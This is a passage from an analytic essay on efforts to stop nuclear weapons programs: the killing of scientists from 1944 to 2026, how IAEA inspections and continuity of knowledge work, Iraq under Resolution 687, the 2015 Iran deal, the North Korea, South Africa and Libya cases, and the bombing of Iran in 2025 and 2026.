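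Attackers choose their targets, and one who knew the only two people with a vital skill could deprive a program of it by killing both. But this takes very good intelligence. William Tobey, a former senior American nonproliferation official, judged the benefits of such killings "modest at best" in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey 2012), saying they might delay a program but not halt it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished the article as *Overview* (Tobey 2020) after another killing in Iran. Tobey points out that an attacker must know a secret program's daily work and predict whose skills it will need next. Past achievement and seniority are poor guides to this. In a program that has moved from physics to manufacturing, the technicians who run the machines may be the hardest people to replace.

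The first known plot was against the German physicist Werner Heisenberg. In December 1944 the American intelligence officer Moe Berg went to hear him lecture in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and orders to put him out of action if he gave any sign that a German bomb was nearly finished. Heisenberg gave none, and Berg let him live. The Americans knew Heisenberg better than most later attackers have known their targets, because several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with him. Even so, Tobey says these scientists tended to overestimate his role in a German program that was not close to a bomb.

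### Foreign experts in Egypt and Iraq

Egypt's rocket program of the early 1960s should have been vulnerable to losing scientists, because it depended on a small group of German engineers and Egypt had few people who could replace them. Some of the engineers had worked on rockets for Hitler. In 1962 Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, began a campaign against them called Operation Damocles. Heinz Krug, whose company bought parts for the program, disappeared in September, and historians attribute his death to the Mossad. Parcel bombs maimed a German secretary and killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. In early 1963 a gunman shot at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert, and missed.

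The campaign killed about six people, none of them a leading rocket engineer. The killings and threats did frighten the Germans, however. Swiss police arrested two agents in March 1963 for threatening an engineer's daughter, and the scandal contributed to the Mossad director's resignation. West Germany then helped draw the engineers home with offers of other jobs. Most had left within a few years, and Egypt never got a working guidance system. Losing these experts seriously damaged the program, but they may have left as much for better pay at home as out of fear.

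Iraq's nuclear program also relied on foreigners. Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian engineer with a leading role in the program, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel on 14 June 1980. The police never identified the killer, though many writers suspect the Mossad. That year the Mossad also allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, and his firm's offices as a warning to other Europeans. Neither attack stopped foreign help, and France delivered its reactor fuel as planned. Iraq did lack skilled personnel, however, which a source quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi called the program's "nuclear Achilles heel". By 1991 Iraq had produced at least five bomb designs, but none was ready to build.

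Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery expert, was harder to replace than el-Meshad. He was designing an enormous gun for Iraq, separate from its nuclear program, when an unknown attacker shot him outside his Brussels apartment in March 1990, leaving $20,000 in his pocket. Iraq never finished the gun, but British customs officers seized parts of the barrel a few weeks after the killing, and the Gulf War followed within a year, so nobody can say how much his death mattered.

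### Iran's scientists from 2007 to 2020

Iran had far more trained people than Egypt or Iraq. The first suspicious death was in January 2007, when Ardeshir Hassanpour, who worked at a uranium conversion plant, died of gas poisoning, possibly in an industrial accident. The clearer cases began in January 2010, when a bomb on a motorbike killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi. In November, another bomb killed the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari, and a separate one wounded Fereydoun Abbasi the same day. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011. In January 2012, a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, and his driver.

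From 2010 to 2012, attackers killed four specialists and one bystander. Most observers blame Israel, which denied involvement at the time. The killings did not visibly set back enrichment, and Iran's uranium stock kept growing. Abbasi recovered and became head of Iran's atomic energy organization.

The uranium stock is an incomplete measure, though, because some of the victims were suspected of being experts in building the weapon itself. According to American intelligence, Iran had suspended its organized weapons effort in 2003. Killing a weapon designer after that could slow the project only if Iran's leaders revived it, and outsiders would not see the delay until then.

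The most prominent victim of this period was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom many regard as the architect of the earlier weapons effort. He died near Tehran in November 2020 in an ambush with a remote-controlled machine gun, and no one else is known to have died. The Washington Post reported at the time that his death would have little effect on Iran's current program. Later intelligence supports that view. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2023 the CIA saw signs of Iranian research into a crude bomb. The agency thought Iran could make one in about six months from its existing enriched uranium if its supreme leader allowed it. Iran evidently still had people who could work on a weapon thirteen years after the first bombings in Tehran.

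### The killings of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Israel killed scientists in the opening minutes of a wider air campaign and, this time, immediately said so. Its analysts had listed the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran and cut the list to about a dozen targets. Israel says it killed 11. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (2025), by the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, puts the number at 14 or more. The dead included Abbasi, who had survived the bomb in 2010, and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi. Jordan and Whitlark describe the victims as potential successors to Fakhrizadeh.

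The missile and bomb strikes fell far short of mass killing, but they killed many more bystanders than the shootings and magnetic bombs of the previous decade. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes on scientists. The strike on Tehranchi's apartment building killed 10 civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Another strike targeted Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, who was out, and killed his 17-year-old son. Eleven days later, Israel killed Saber and 15 civilians at a relative's home, where he had gone to mourn. Israeli officials told Mekhennet and colleagues that they had tried to minimize civilian casualties.

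More scientists died in the war that began in February 2026, though their number is less well established. Iranian state media commemorate the dead of both wars together, as in Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026). Press TV's *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026) names one scientist killed in the later war, Mahsa Taheri, who worked on missiles. Most of the known targets in 2025 were senior. Taheri's death could mean that the attackers had started targeting younger specialists, or only that she was in a building they bombed.

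People disagree widely about the effect of the 2025 killings, and those best placed to know have reasons to mislead. An Israeli commander told Frontline's television documentary *Strike on Iran* (2026) that removing Iran's leading nuclear scientists was a major setback for the project. Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the killings had "zero impact" because the victims were university lecturers who did not work for him. Officials from Israel, the United States and the IAEA think the June 2025 attacks as a whole probably set Iran back by years. That estimate includes the effect of wrecking the enrichment plants, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the killings.

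Both the recent and the older evidence on killing scientists is thin. Whitlark said in a 2022 talk, summarized in the Notre Dame International Security Center's *Targeting the Talent*, that she had identified only 48 killings of scientists working on nuclear weapons projects, which she remarked is not many if the method works. She and Jordan have since assembled nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025, but these also include captures, threats and injuries. The attackers usually stay silent, and the target state hides both what the victims did and how well others replaced them. Most of the killings also coincided with sabotage, sanctions or bombing. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that killing scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to destroy one, and Tobey wrote much the same in 2012.

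### Skills, recruits and protection

A killing can slow a program by removing a skill, by frightening other people away, or by forcing the state to spend money and effort on protection. In Iran the loss of skill was probably small. Jordan and Whitlark say there may be thousands more scientists in the country. Of the 100 people Israel listed as most important, 89 were still alive after the 11 deaths. Eslami's remark about lecturers is less reassuring for Iran than he intended, because experienced teachers pass on tacit knowledge. But the victims were mostly older and had already been teaching for years. A source told Frontline that Iran had spent a decade or longer pushing people to train in theoretical physics and nuclear work. Tehranchi's brother said of the professors that "they might be gone, but their knowledge isn't lost to our country".

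Fear worked best in Egypt, where the experts were foreigners who could go home and find other work. Iranian scientists have fewer ways to leave their work. Hecker and Milani, in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, note that the Iranian government has also intimidated and imprisoned its scientists, so refusing to work may be dangerous too. Some young Iranians may have chosen another field because of the killings, but nobody has counted them.

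Protecting scientists also burdens a program, but this burden is equally hard to measure. Fakhrizadeh was killed despite traveling with armed guards. A threatened program may also hide its staff, split them into small groups and limit what each is told. If judgment passes from person to person, as MacKenzie and Spinardi found, these measures could slow the training of newcomers more than the deaths do. The secrecy also makes the program harder for outsiders to follow, which Tobey counts as a serious disadvantage for the attacker.

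### Replacement, resolve and lost access

Tobey doubts that any country could be large enough to support a nuclear weapons program but too small to survive the loss of several individuals. He thinks the US Army would very likely have found another capable manager if General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had died. Iran's political system was similarly resilient in 2026, when it rapidly replaced the leaders it lost, including the supreme leader, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). This is only weak evidence about scientists, however, because filling a political office is easier than replacing a scientist's skills.

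Killings can also make a government more determined. Thousands of people attended the funerals of Tehranchi, Abbasi and the commanders killed in June 2025, and the two scientists were described on posters in Tehran as martyrs. The Georgia Tech researchers warn that such campaigns may strengthen domestic support for a government, which could then work harder on its nuclear program. Revenge is another danger. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said in 2011 that his country would not retaliate. In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, a magnetic bomb in New Delhi wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat. Israel blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

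Some of the clearest effects of the killings have been on inspections. IAEA inspectors need to know who does what in a nuclear program and to talk to those people, and the killings gave Iran a reason, or a pretext, to refuse. In September 2011 Abbasi complained to the agency's member states that the names of murdered scientists had appeared in sanctions documents, and he urged the agency to clear its name. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and threatened to restrict inspections unless other countries lifted sanctions. Iran began the enrichment in January 2021 and cut back the inspectors' access in February. Lawmakers had already been angry about American sanctions for two years, so the killing probably hastened the law more than it caused it. After the war of June 2025 Iran barred inspectors from key facilities, though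 the bombing of those facilities would have given it a reason to do so even if no scientist had died.

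## Inspections and negotiated limits

Access for inspectors matters because inspection has produced the clearest success in the record. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors found and dismantled a program that American bombers had partly missed, and Iraq never restarted it. But inspectors had failed in Iraq before 1991, and they later failed in North Korea. They used similar techniques in all these cases, but they had different degrees of access, and the governments had different expectations of what they would get for letting them in.

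### How inspection works

Inspection starts with a declaration, in which a government lists its nuclear facilities and the material in each. Any undeclared facility or material found later is evidence of a breach, whatever the government says it was for.

Inspectors check the declaration by accounting. They take the amount present at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because no measurement is exact. A plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 10 kilograms, which is more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

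Stored material is easier to check. Suppose a store holds 200 canisters, each with 2.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A government would have to empty ten of them to get 25 kilograms. Inspectors who opened 40 canisters at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty canister.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes a seal as a device that indicates tampering. Opening a sealed container should leave a trace, though the seal won't keep anyone out. Some seals are single-use, with unique markings that inspectors compare with their records. Others monitor a loop of optical fiber and log every opening. Where the state agrees, this equipment can send its data directly to the agency.

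Environmental sampling can reveal work that a government has not declared. Inspectors wipe equipment and walls with ultraclean cloth, and laboratories examine particles a few thousandths of a millimeter wide. The mix of isotopes in one particle can show how highly enriched the uranium is. A government that claims it never enriched uranium beyond 5 percent will have trouble explaining a particle enriched to 60 percent. Because stray dust could produce a false accusation, inspectors take samples in teams of at least two, and only one of them touches the cloth.

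To follow up on a suspicious particle, inspectors need access to the place it came from, even if the government never declared the site. They can seek access under an Additional Protocol or through a special inspection. If the government refuses, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. The steps before that referral only produce information. They stop a program if its leaders expect to be discovered early enough, and to face serious enough consequences, that secret work isn't worth the risk.

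### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors cannot remeasure everything on every visit, so they depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that what they once verified is still there and unaltered. A broken seal or a dead camera interrupts the record. The IAEA notes that this does not necessarily mean anyone has removed material, and that the way to settle the question is to verify the material again.

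That remedy works for a known quantity of uranium that is still in its container, but it works badly for things that somebody may have made during the gap. Suppose a workshop can build 100 centrifuges a month, and its cameras are off for six months. The owner later presents 400 new machines. Inspectors can count them, but the workshop had time to build 600, and no measurement there will show whether another 200 exist. Switching the cameras back on doesn't help, because they can't record what has already happened. Every later estimate of breakout time will have to allow for 200 extra machines unless the owner opens its production and purchasing records and the inspectors believe them.

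Iran created a gap of this kind when it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from its centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed the cameras in June 2022. The agency has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025.

### Iraq under Resolution 687

Before 1991 the IAEA inspected only the fuel and reactors that Iraq declared. Thome (1992), who served on the IAEA team that later searched the country, recalls that the agency knew little beyond what it had learned from these twice-yearly inspections. Iraq did its enrichment work in other buildings, some on the same site at Tuwaitha, and inspectors had no practical way to demand entry.

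After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq's acceptance of its terms. Iraq had 15 days to declare all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. It also had to accept immediate inspections, the destruction or removal of everything prohibited, and monitoring afterwards. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the IAEA set up an Action Team for the nuclear one. UNSCOM could also designate sites for inspection that Iraq had not declared. In return, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, was to end once the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

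Besides its leaders, the Action Team had only three senior professionals and two clerical staff, and it borrowed experts from IAEA member states. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, count 39 inspections under UNSCOM by mid-1992, 12 of them at nuclear facilities.

The inspectors' most important find was a large collection of documents, which they seized in Baghdad in September 1991. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force and returned them about six hours later without those on weapon design. According to an IAEA report published by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors still secured enough to prove that the Al Atheer complex was for developing nuclear weapons. The inspectors found more documents the next day, and Iraqi guards kept them surrounded in a parking lot for four days. Iraq later allowed the demolition of the main buildings at Al Atheer rather than admit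 what they were for.

Inspectors also had the huge magnets from Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program destroyed. An inspection report in the United Nations archive records that 68 unused Soviet fuel assemblies, containing uranium enriched to 80 percent, were flown to the Soviet Union. Iraq had planned to use this uranium to build a bomb more quickly. The remaining highly enriched fuel was removed by early 1994.

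Iraq tried to limit what the inspectors learned. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran its centrifuge research, later described how workers stripped his laboratory at Rashdiya to its frame, took away the topsoil and rebuilt the interior to remove any trace of enriched uranium. The largest remaining secrets came out only in August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to boxes of documents on Kamal's chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them.

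After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for weapons. The Duelfer Report, the group's final report in 2004, judged that Iraq had not worked on nuclear weapon design since 1991. Charles Duelfer, the group's leader, told the US Senate that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

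Iraq is an unusually good comparison because the same ruler lost nuclear facilities to bombing twice. Saddam rebuilt on a larger scale after 1981 but did not rebuild after 1991, although his scientists knew far more by then and the CIA thought in 1993 that Iraq still had over 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. Domestic expertise, which was probably why Iraq could rebuild after Osirak, was therefore not enough to bring the program back. Obeidi recalled that Saddam at first ordered the centrifuge work to resume in 1991. Saddam reversed the order when the Security Council threatened renewed force and inspectors were about to arrive.

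Military and economic pressure contributed to the inspectors' success in Iraq. The country had just lost a war, it could not freely sell its oil, and American and British aircraft patrolled large parts of it. Sanctions also caused severe hardship for ordinary Iraqis, so this method was harsher than the word "inspection" suggests. But sanctions and bombing could not have found the hidden equipment or shown that the work had ended.

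### A success that went unrecognized

UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the IAEA's inspectors left with them. The IAEA said in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute that it had by then formed a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear program and dismantled the program. But according to Arms Control Today, senior American officials said in 2002 that Iraq had an active nuclear weapons program, and this claim became one of the main justifications for war. Inspectors returned in November 2002. Early in March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived program. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

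An inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence that no program exists. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a hidden program, and inspectors would detect such a program 70 percent of the time. If they find nothing, by Bayes' rule the government should still put the chance at about 55 percent. The inspectors would have to be 95 percent reliable to bring it down to about 17 percent. Few governments trusted inspections in Iraq that much, since the IAEA had missed a vast program there before 1991. The four years without inspectors had also broken continuity of knowledge, though the NTI notes that the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Saddam had restarted nuclear work in that time.

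Saddam made the inspectors' task harder by secretly destroying most of his undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991, along with many of the records. When he later said truthfully that he had none left, he could not prove it. Every late disclosure, including the papers at the chicken farm, made Iraq look like a skilled deceiver with more to hide.

The political scientist Reid Pauly blames the other side as well. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to a book on threats against nuclear programs, he describes an "assurance dilemma". A threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it punishment, but much of what makes a threat frightening also makes the punishment look inevitable. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he gradually concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. He had reason to think so. In 1997 the US secretary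 of state, Madeleine Albright, said she disagreed that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and that October Congress made the removal of Saddam's government official American policy.

Saddam may have misjudged what full disclosure would have brought him in 1991, when the offer of sanctions relief was new. By 2003, probably nothing he could have shown the inspectors would have prevented the invasion. The inspections had ended Iraq's nuclear program with hardly any violence, but they did not prevent a war over that program in which well over a hundred thousand people died.

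### The Iran deal of 2015

Iran had not lost a war, so limits on its nuclear program had to be negotiated. In July 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. These were the main limits on enrichment, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015).

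| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, all IR-1s, with 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20 percent, until early 2014 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |

The limits reinforced one another. At 3.67 percent, 300 kilograms of uranium contains about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half the amount in 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. To make a bomb, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent is most of the work of reaching weapons grade, and Iran would have had to do it with a third of its centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) puts breakout time at two to three months before the negotiations and 12 months under the deal. A year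 would have given inspectors time to notice and other governments time to respond.

To make it harder for Iran to build a secret plant, the deal let inspectors monitor the production of centrifuge rotors for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. A secret plant would therefore have needed its own secret supply of machines and uranium. If Iran disputed a request to visit an undeclared site, a commission of the signatories could settle the matter within 24 days.

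Critics objected that the JCPOA's main limits would expire, after which Iran could legally expand its nuclear program, and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. The first objection is correct about the main limits. The deal was designed to delay Iran's program, and its permanent promises would hold only if Iran remained willing to keep them. Pauly's argument counts against the objection about missiles. He thinks Iran agreed partly because the Obama administration had separated the nuclear demands from the others, so concessions on enrichment would bring relief even if the other disputes continued.

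The deal failed before any of the main limits expired. President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step. Breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020. In April 2021 Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 20 to 60 percent. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days.

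The Arms Control Association (2022) pointed out that Iran could take down and store its advanced centrifuges fairly easily, but could not unlearn what it had discovered by running them. The association expected this knowledge to affect breakout time only slightly if all sides returned to the deal, which they never did.

Measured by breakout time, the JCPOA set Iran's nuclear program back further than Stuxnet did on any estimate that fits the inspection data, and it did so without killing anyone. The gain lasted about three and a half years, from January 2016, when the limits took effect, to the summer of 2019. It is unclear how long it would have lasted if the United States had stayed in the deal.

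### North Korea, South Africa and Libya

In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating but nobody could impose the consequences. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples showed it had done so several times and so probably had more than it admitted. This discovery led to a request for a special inspection, which North Korea refused in 1993.

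China opposed sanctions, and the Security Council did not impose them. The United States judged a strike too dangerous. Instead, in 1994, it agreed to supply fuel oil and arrange for two power reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium production. For eight years IAEA inspectors used seals and cameras to confirm that the declared reactor and reprocessing plant were idle. But in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped. In December North Korea broke the seals and expelled the inspectors. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. The freeze substantially delayed plutonium production, but it left the plants intact and North Korea ready to restart them.

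South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the world only in 1993. Inspectors then compared its production records with the remaining uranium and found nothing to suggest that any was missing. Inspection did not cause South Africa to disarm, and outside pressure seems to have had little to do with the decision. According to Pauly, South African leaders had refused to join the treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they believed that the sanctions imposed over apartheid would continue anyway. By 1989 the Cold War was ending, and the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority successor.

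Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs under pressure. Muammar Qaddafi had sought a nuclear bomb since 1970, and around 2001 his government paid A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani trafficker, at least $100 million for an enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. Secret talks with the United States and Britain began in March 2003, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would end both programs. By September 2004 everything it had bought from Khan had left the country. The Carnegie Endowment reported that inspectors had found the disarmament transparent and almost complete.

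American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with frightening Qaddafi into the deal. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of his book, Pauly argues that fear by itself made Qaddafi hold on to the program, because he suspected a trap. He kept buying equipment until late 2003. In Pauly's account, he changed his mind because of how the Americans and British used their intelligence. When they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya that October, they told the Libyans but did not announce it publicly. In November they gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing the purchases with the head of the Libyan program. It was less dangerous for Qaddafi to admit what the Americans and British already knew, and their secrecy suggested that they were not collecting excuses for an attack. Qaddafi hesitated again when American soldiers captured Saddam in mid-December, and the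 British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to reassure him by telephone.

Libya also had less to give up than Iraq or South Africa, because it had so few trained people that its program might never have produced a bomb. Pauly replies that Qaddafi believed in the program and had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and that this matters more for explaining his choice to give it up than whether the centrifuges would have worked.

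### Why a government would comply

A government that lets inspectors in gives up some protection immediately in exchange for promises about the future. To agree to this, it must expect to survive. From 1986 until the late 1990s, the United States was trying to overthrow Qaddafi, so no concession on weapons could have satisfied Washington, and Libya had nothing to bargain for. A government must also gain something, as Iran did from sanctions relief in 2016, and believe that the other side will keep its word after the weapon or program is gone. Iraq cooperated less as Saddam lost that belief.

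Inspections therefore give Premise 1 of the precedent argument real but conditional support. Inspectors have helped to stop programs permanently without killing anyone, in cases where a government could choose whether to disarm and the states opposing it cared more about disarming it than about removing it.

Libya's later history made such promises harder to believe. Qaddafi complained as early as November 2004 that his rewards were too small to encourage Iran or North Korea to follow him. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* reports that Libya had asked for a security guarantee and not received one, and that Qaddafi worried, among other things, that Western powers might one day support an uprising against him. Britain and Libya did sign a joint letter in 2006 promising not to use force against each other. In March 2011 Britain, France, the United States and their allies intervened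 to support an uprising in Libya, and in October rebels killed Qaddafi. Memoirs by President Obama and his advisers suggest that they hardly discussed the 2003 bargain when they decided to intervene. They were mainly concerned with preventing a massacre.

In *Libya's lesson for North Korea*, Mira Rapp-Hooper and the political theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that a dictator who wants to keep power should keep his nuclear weapons. North Korea's government called the Libyan deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", as quoted in *The Wrong Model*. In 2016 its news agency cited Saddam and Qaddafi as rulers destroyed after giving up their nuclear programs, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*.

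North Korea had already tested two bombs by 2011, so Qaddafi's fall that year cannot explain why it built them, and its government had a strong incentive to publicize a case that justified keeping them. Iran is stronger evidence against the argument. It accepted the JCPOA less than four years after Qaddafi's death, which Pauly takes as a sign that careful assurances can overcome a bad reputation. But later agreements may still have required larger concessions because of Libya, and the US withdrawal from the JCPOA in 2018 gave Iran a more direct reason to doubt American promises than Qaddafi's fate did.

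## Repeated bombing of a mature program: Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran is the hardest test of premise 1. Iraq and Syria each had one main site, but in June 2025 Iran had nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, many of them in buried halls or under a mountain. It also had thousands of people with the training to replace them. Its attackers were far stronger, and they had already tried sabotage, assassination and sanctions.

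Iran also had a stock of near-bomb-grade uranium, which the IAEA estimated at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. By the usual measure of enrichment effort, reaching 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work of making bomb-grade uranium. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, therefore warned that Iran could make as many as 10 bombs if it enriched the stock further, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

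### From June 2025 to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The visit never took place because Israel started bombing on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israeli aircraft attacked nuclear sites, missile depots, commanders and scientists for 12 days. The United States joined in on the night of 21 June. Its B-2 bombers dropped GBU-57s, very heavy bunker-busting bombs, on Natanz and Fordow, and cruise missiles hit the tunnel entrances at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

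Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. On 9 September it agreed to a process for letting them back, but did nothing to carry it out. UN sanctions returned in late September. In November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran, Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi declared the September agreement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

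On 28 February 2026, after another round of talks between Iran and the United States ended without a deal, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American forces concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel also hit several nuclear sites. According to a Jerusalem Post report on satellite image analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, the strikes on the nuclear program mostly targeted places suspected of weapons development. These strikes did little new damage to the enrichment plants, which were already in ruins.

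A truce in early April led to a memorandum of understanding, which Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) dates to 18 June. The memorandum gave the two governments 60 days to settle the future of the nuclear program and the sanctions. Iran's main concession was to give up or dilute its 60 percent uranium, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*. But the truce broke down in July after Iranian attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the 17 August deadline passed without a deal.

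On 12 November President Trump said the United States did not need an agreement. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that the enriched uranium will not go to another country. On 5 December Araghchi said that talks could resume if Washington was serious. The same day, state media published an interview in which an Iranian naval commander said the strait was still closed and vowed to break the American blockade.

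### What the bombs destroyed

Five months after the June 2025 strikes, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, used satellite images to examine the damage. At Natanz, the strikes had destroyed the pilot enrichment plant and the power supply, and two GBU-57 bombs had probably gone straight into the buried main hall. At Fordow, bombs had struck the ventilation shafts, which the plant needs to run. Isfahan had lost the facility that made uranium hexafluoride gas for the centrifuges and a building equipped to turn enriched uranium into metal, the form a bomb needs. A workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, which Iran had repaired after sabotage in 2021, was also in ruins.

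Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) quotes the think tank's finding that the three bombed sites had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium. Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment. Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges, compared with the think tank's figure of 22,000 for the June strikes.

Iran had rebuilt very little of this by November 2025. At Natanz it had not repaired any buildings. It had scattered at least 19 large chillers from the cooling system, which a working plant would have needed, around the grounds, probably so that another raid could not destroy them all. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran could not enrich uranium or make centrifuges in significant numbers. To recover, Iran would have to import a lot of equipment that the renewed sanctions prohibit.

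### What survived

The enriched uranium apparently survived. The IAEA believes about half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj News' *US intelligence* (2026). Albright's institute estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms are there, perhaps as much as 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Most of the stock is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which ordinary vehicles could carry. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iran can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

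Iran had also built centrifuges that it never installed, and nobody outside the country knows how many. Even a small number would matter because the 60 percent uranium needs little further enrichment. In principle, 220 machines, or 1 percent of the number the strikes knocked out, could enrich enough of it for one bomb about as fast as all 22,000 could have starting from natural uranium. Iran would still have to get the uranium out, install the machines somewhere with power, and turn the product into metal without the building it lost at Isfahan.

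Iran had continued or resumed some work by November 2025. At Isfahan, it had reinforced one tunnel entrance and put up barriers, about four meters thick in places, that would block a cruise missile flying straight at the entrance. South of Natanz, it was finishing a tunnel complex under a peak known as Pickaxe Mountain, which the June strikes had apparently not hit. Iran had said in 2020 that it would assemble several thousand centrifuges a year there. At Parchin, it had nearly rebuilt a building linked to weapons research about a year after an attack destroyed it. The building contained a large chamber that might be for testing explosives.

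Iran seems to have given this research building priority over its enrichment plants. The building may have been the easier job, since it needs far less equipment than an enrichment hall. But Iran already has enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for several bombs, so it needs a way to build a weapon more urgently than it needs to replace 22,000 centrifuges.

### How long the delay was

Trump said the June 2025 strikes had obliterated the program. Within days, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that an early US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at only a few months. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* collects later views, including that of the American arms control experts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The Twelve-Day War, twelve months later* cites a Pentagon estimate and a second-hand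 Israeli one.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| US intelligence agencies, after the June 2025 strikes | 9 to 12 months to a bomb, up from 3 to 6 |
| Acton and Lewis | Able to build a bomb in a year |
| Pentagon, 2025 | A delay of up to two years |
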